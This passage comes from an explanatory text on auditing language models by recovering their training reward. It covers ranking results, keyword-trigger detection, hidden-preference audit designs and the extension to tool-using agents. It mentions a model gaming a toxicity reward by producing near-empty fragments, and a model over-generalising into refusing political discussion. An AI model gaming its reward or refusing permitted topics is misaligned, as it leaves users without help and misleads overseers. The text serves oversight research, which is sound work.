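| Toxicity: chance of ranking a random non-toxic text above a toxic one | 83% | 92% |
| Helpfulness: trained model's response scored higher | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Helpfulness: chance of ranking a random good text above a bad one | 70% | 70% |

The recovered reward ranked about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, because a trained model doesn't improve every response. The predicted probabilities were off by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average, so they reasonably indicated how reliable the method's rankings were.

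Bou and colleagues also used the recovered toxicity rewards to train the original model again. When trained on the reward from the first batch, the model produced broken fragments that avoided toxic words by barely answering. When trained on rewards from later batches, it produced fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real training reward. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in a single round ranked 76.0% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than one fitted over five rounds. Ranking accuracy may therefore not show whether a reward is safe to optimise.

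They take the narrowing posterior as evidence that the method reduces ambiguity. But a posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, even when the true reward is not among the candidates. Their reward is a linear function of fixed text features, so it can't express every objective that training might have rewarded.

The posterior was more useful for finding unfamiliar text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, uncertainty about the reward distinguished the affected responses from clean ones 86% to 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier did so 55% to 58% of the time, but it wasn't designed for this task. The uncertainty also correlated with distance from the training data at 0.989. With a linear reward, much of that correlation follows from the model itself, because the variance grows as the features move away from their average.

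### Why a recovered reward is not an internal goal

A reward can predict a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't represent or pursue it. In both audits, the recovered reward describes how the trained model's responses differ from the original model's. A model that had learned to avoid certain words could produce the same differences as one that recognises insults. The reward would be equally accurate for both unless the tests included insults made of harmless words.

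A model can also learn something different from what training rewarded. Suppose a toxicity classifier penalises insults, and every insult in the training prompts appears in an argument. The model may learn to avoid arguments. An audit that uses similar prompts could correctly identify the penalty on insults and still fail to predict that the model will refuse to discuss a political disagreement.

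Training another model on the recovered reward shows that the reward is sufficient to produce similar behaviour, but not that the first model contains it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies here, because a rule that produces the model's responses regardless of the reward fits its behaviour with any reward.

In a harder test, one team would train several models with different rewards, including some with a hidden preference, and another team would try to recover the rewards without knowing what to look for. The second team would then predict how each model will behave on prompts where the likely rewards imply different behaviour. Successful predictions would be evidence only about behaviour. To support a claim about internal goals, researchers would also need to find how the model represents the goal and show that changing that representation changes the model's choices.

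### From single responses to agents

The methods in this section come from research experiments with text responses. The largest policy trained in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, and the experiments don't establish how well the methods would work for agents that use software tools over many steps.

Tools remove one of the simplifications, because the next state now depends on the outside world. An agent that chooses to search for a train doesn't control what the website returns. A learner therefore needs the causal form of maximum entropy to avoid treating a lucky search result as the agent's choice. Later prices and error messages also affect how much each earlier action was worth.

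An auditor also needs a record of the options the agent had, just as they would for a human demonstrator. If an agent books an expensive train ticket because the cheaper fare failed to load, a record of only its messages would leave out that failure. The record should include the tool results and the agent's permissions at each step.
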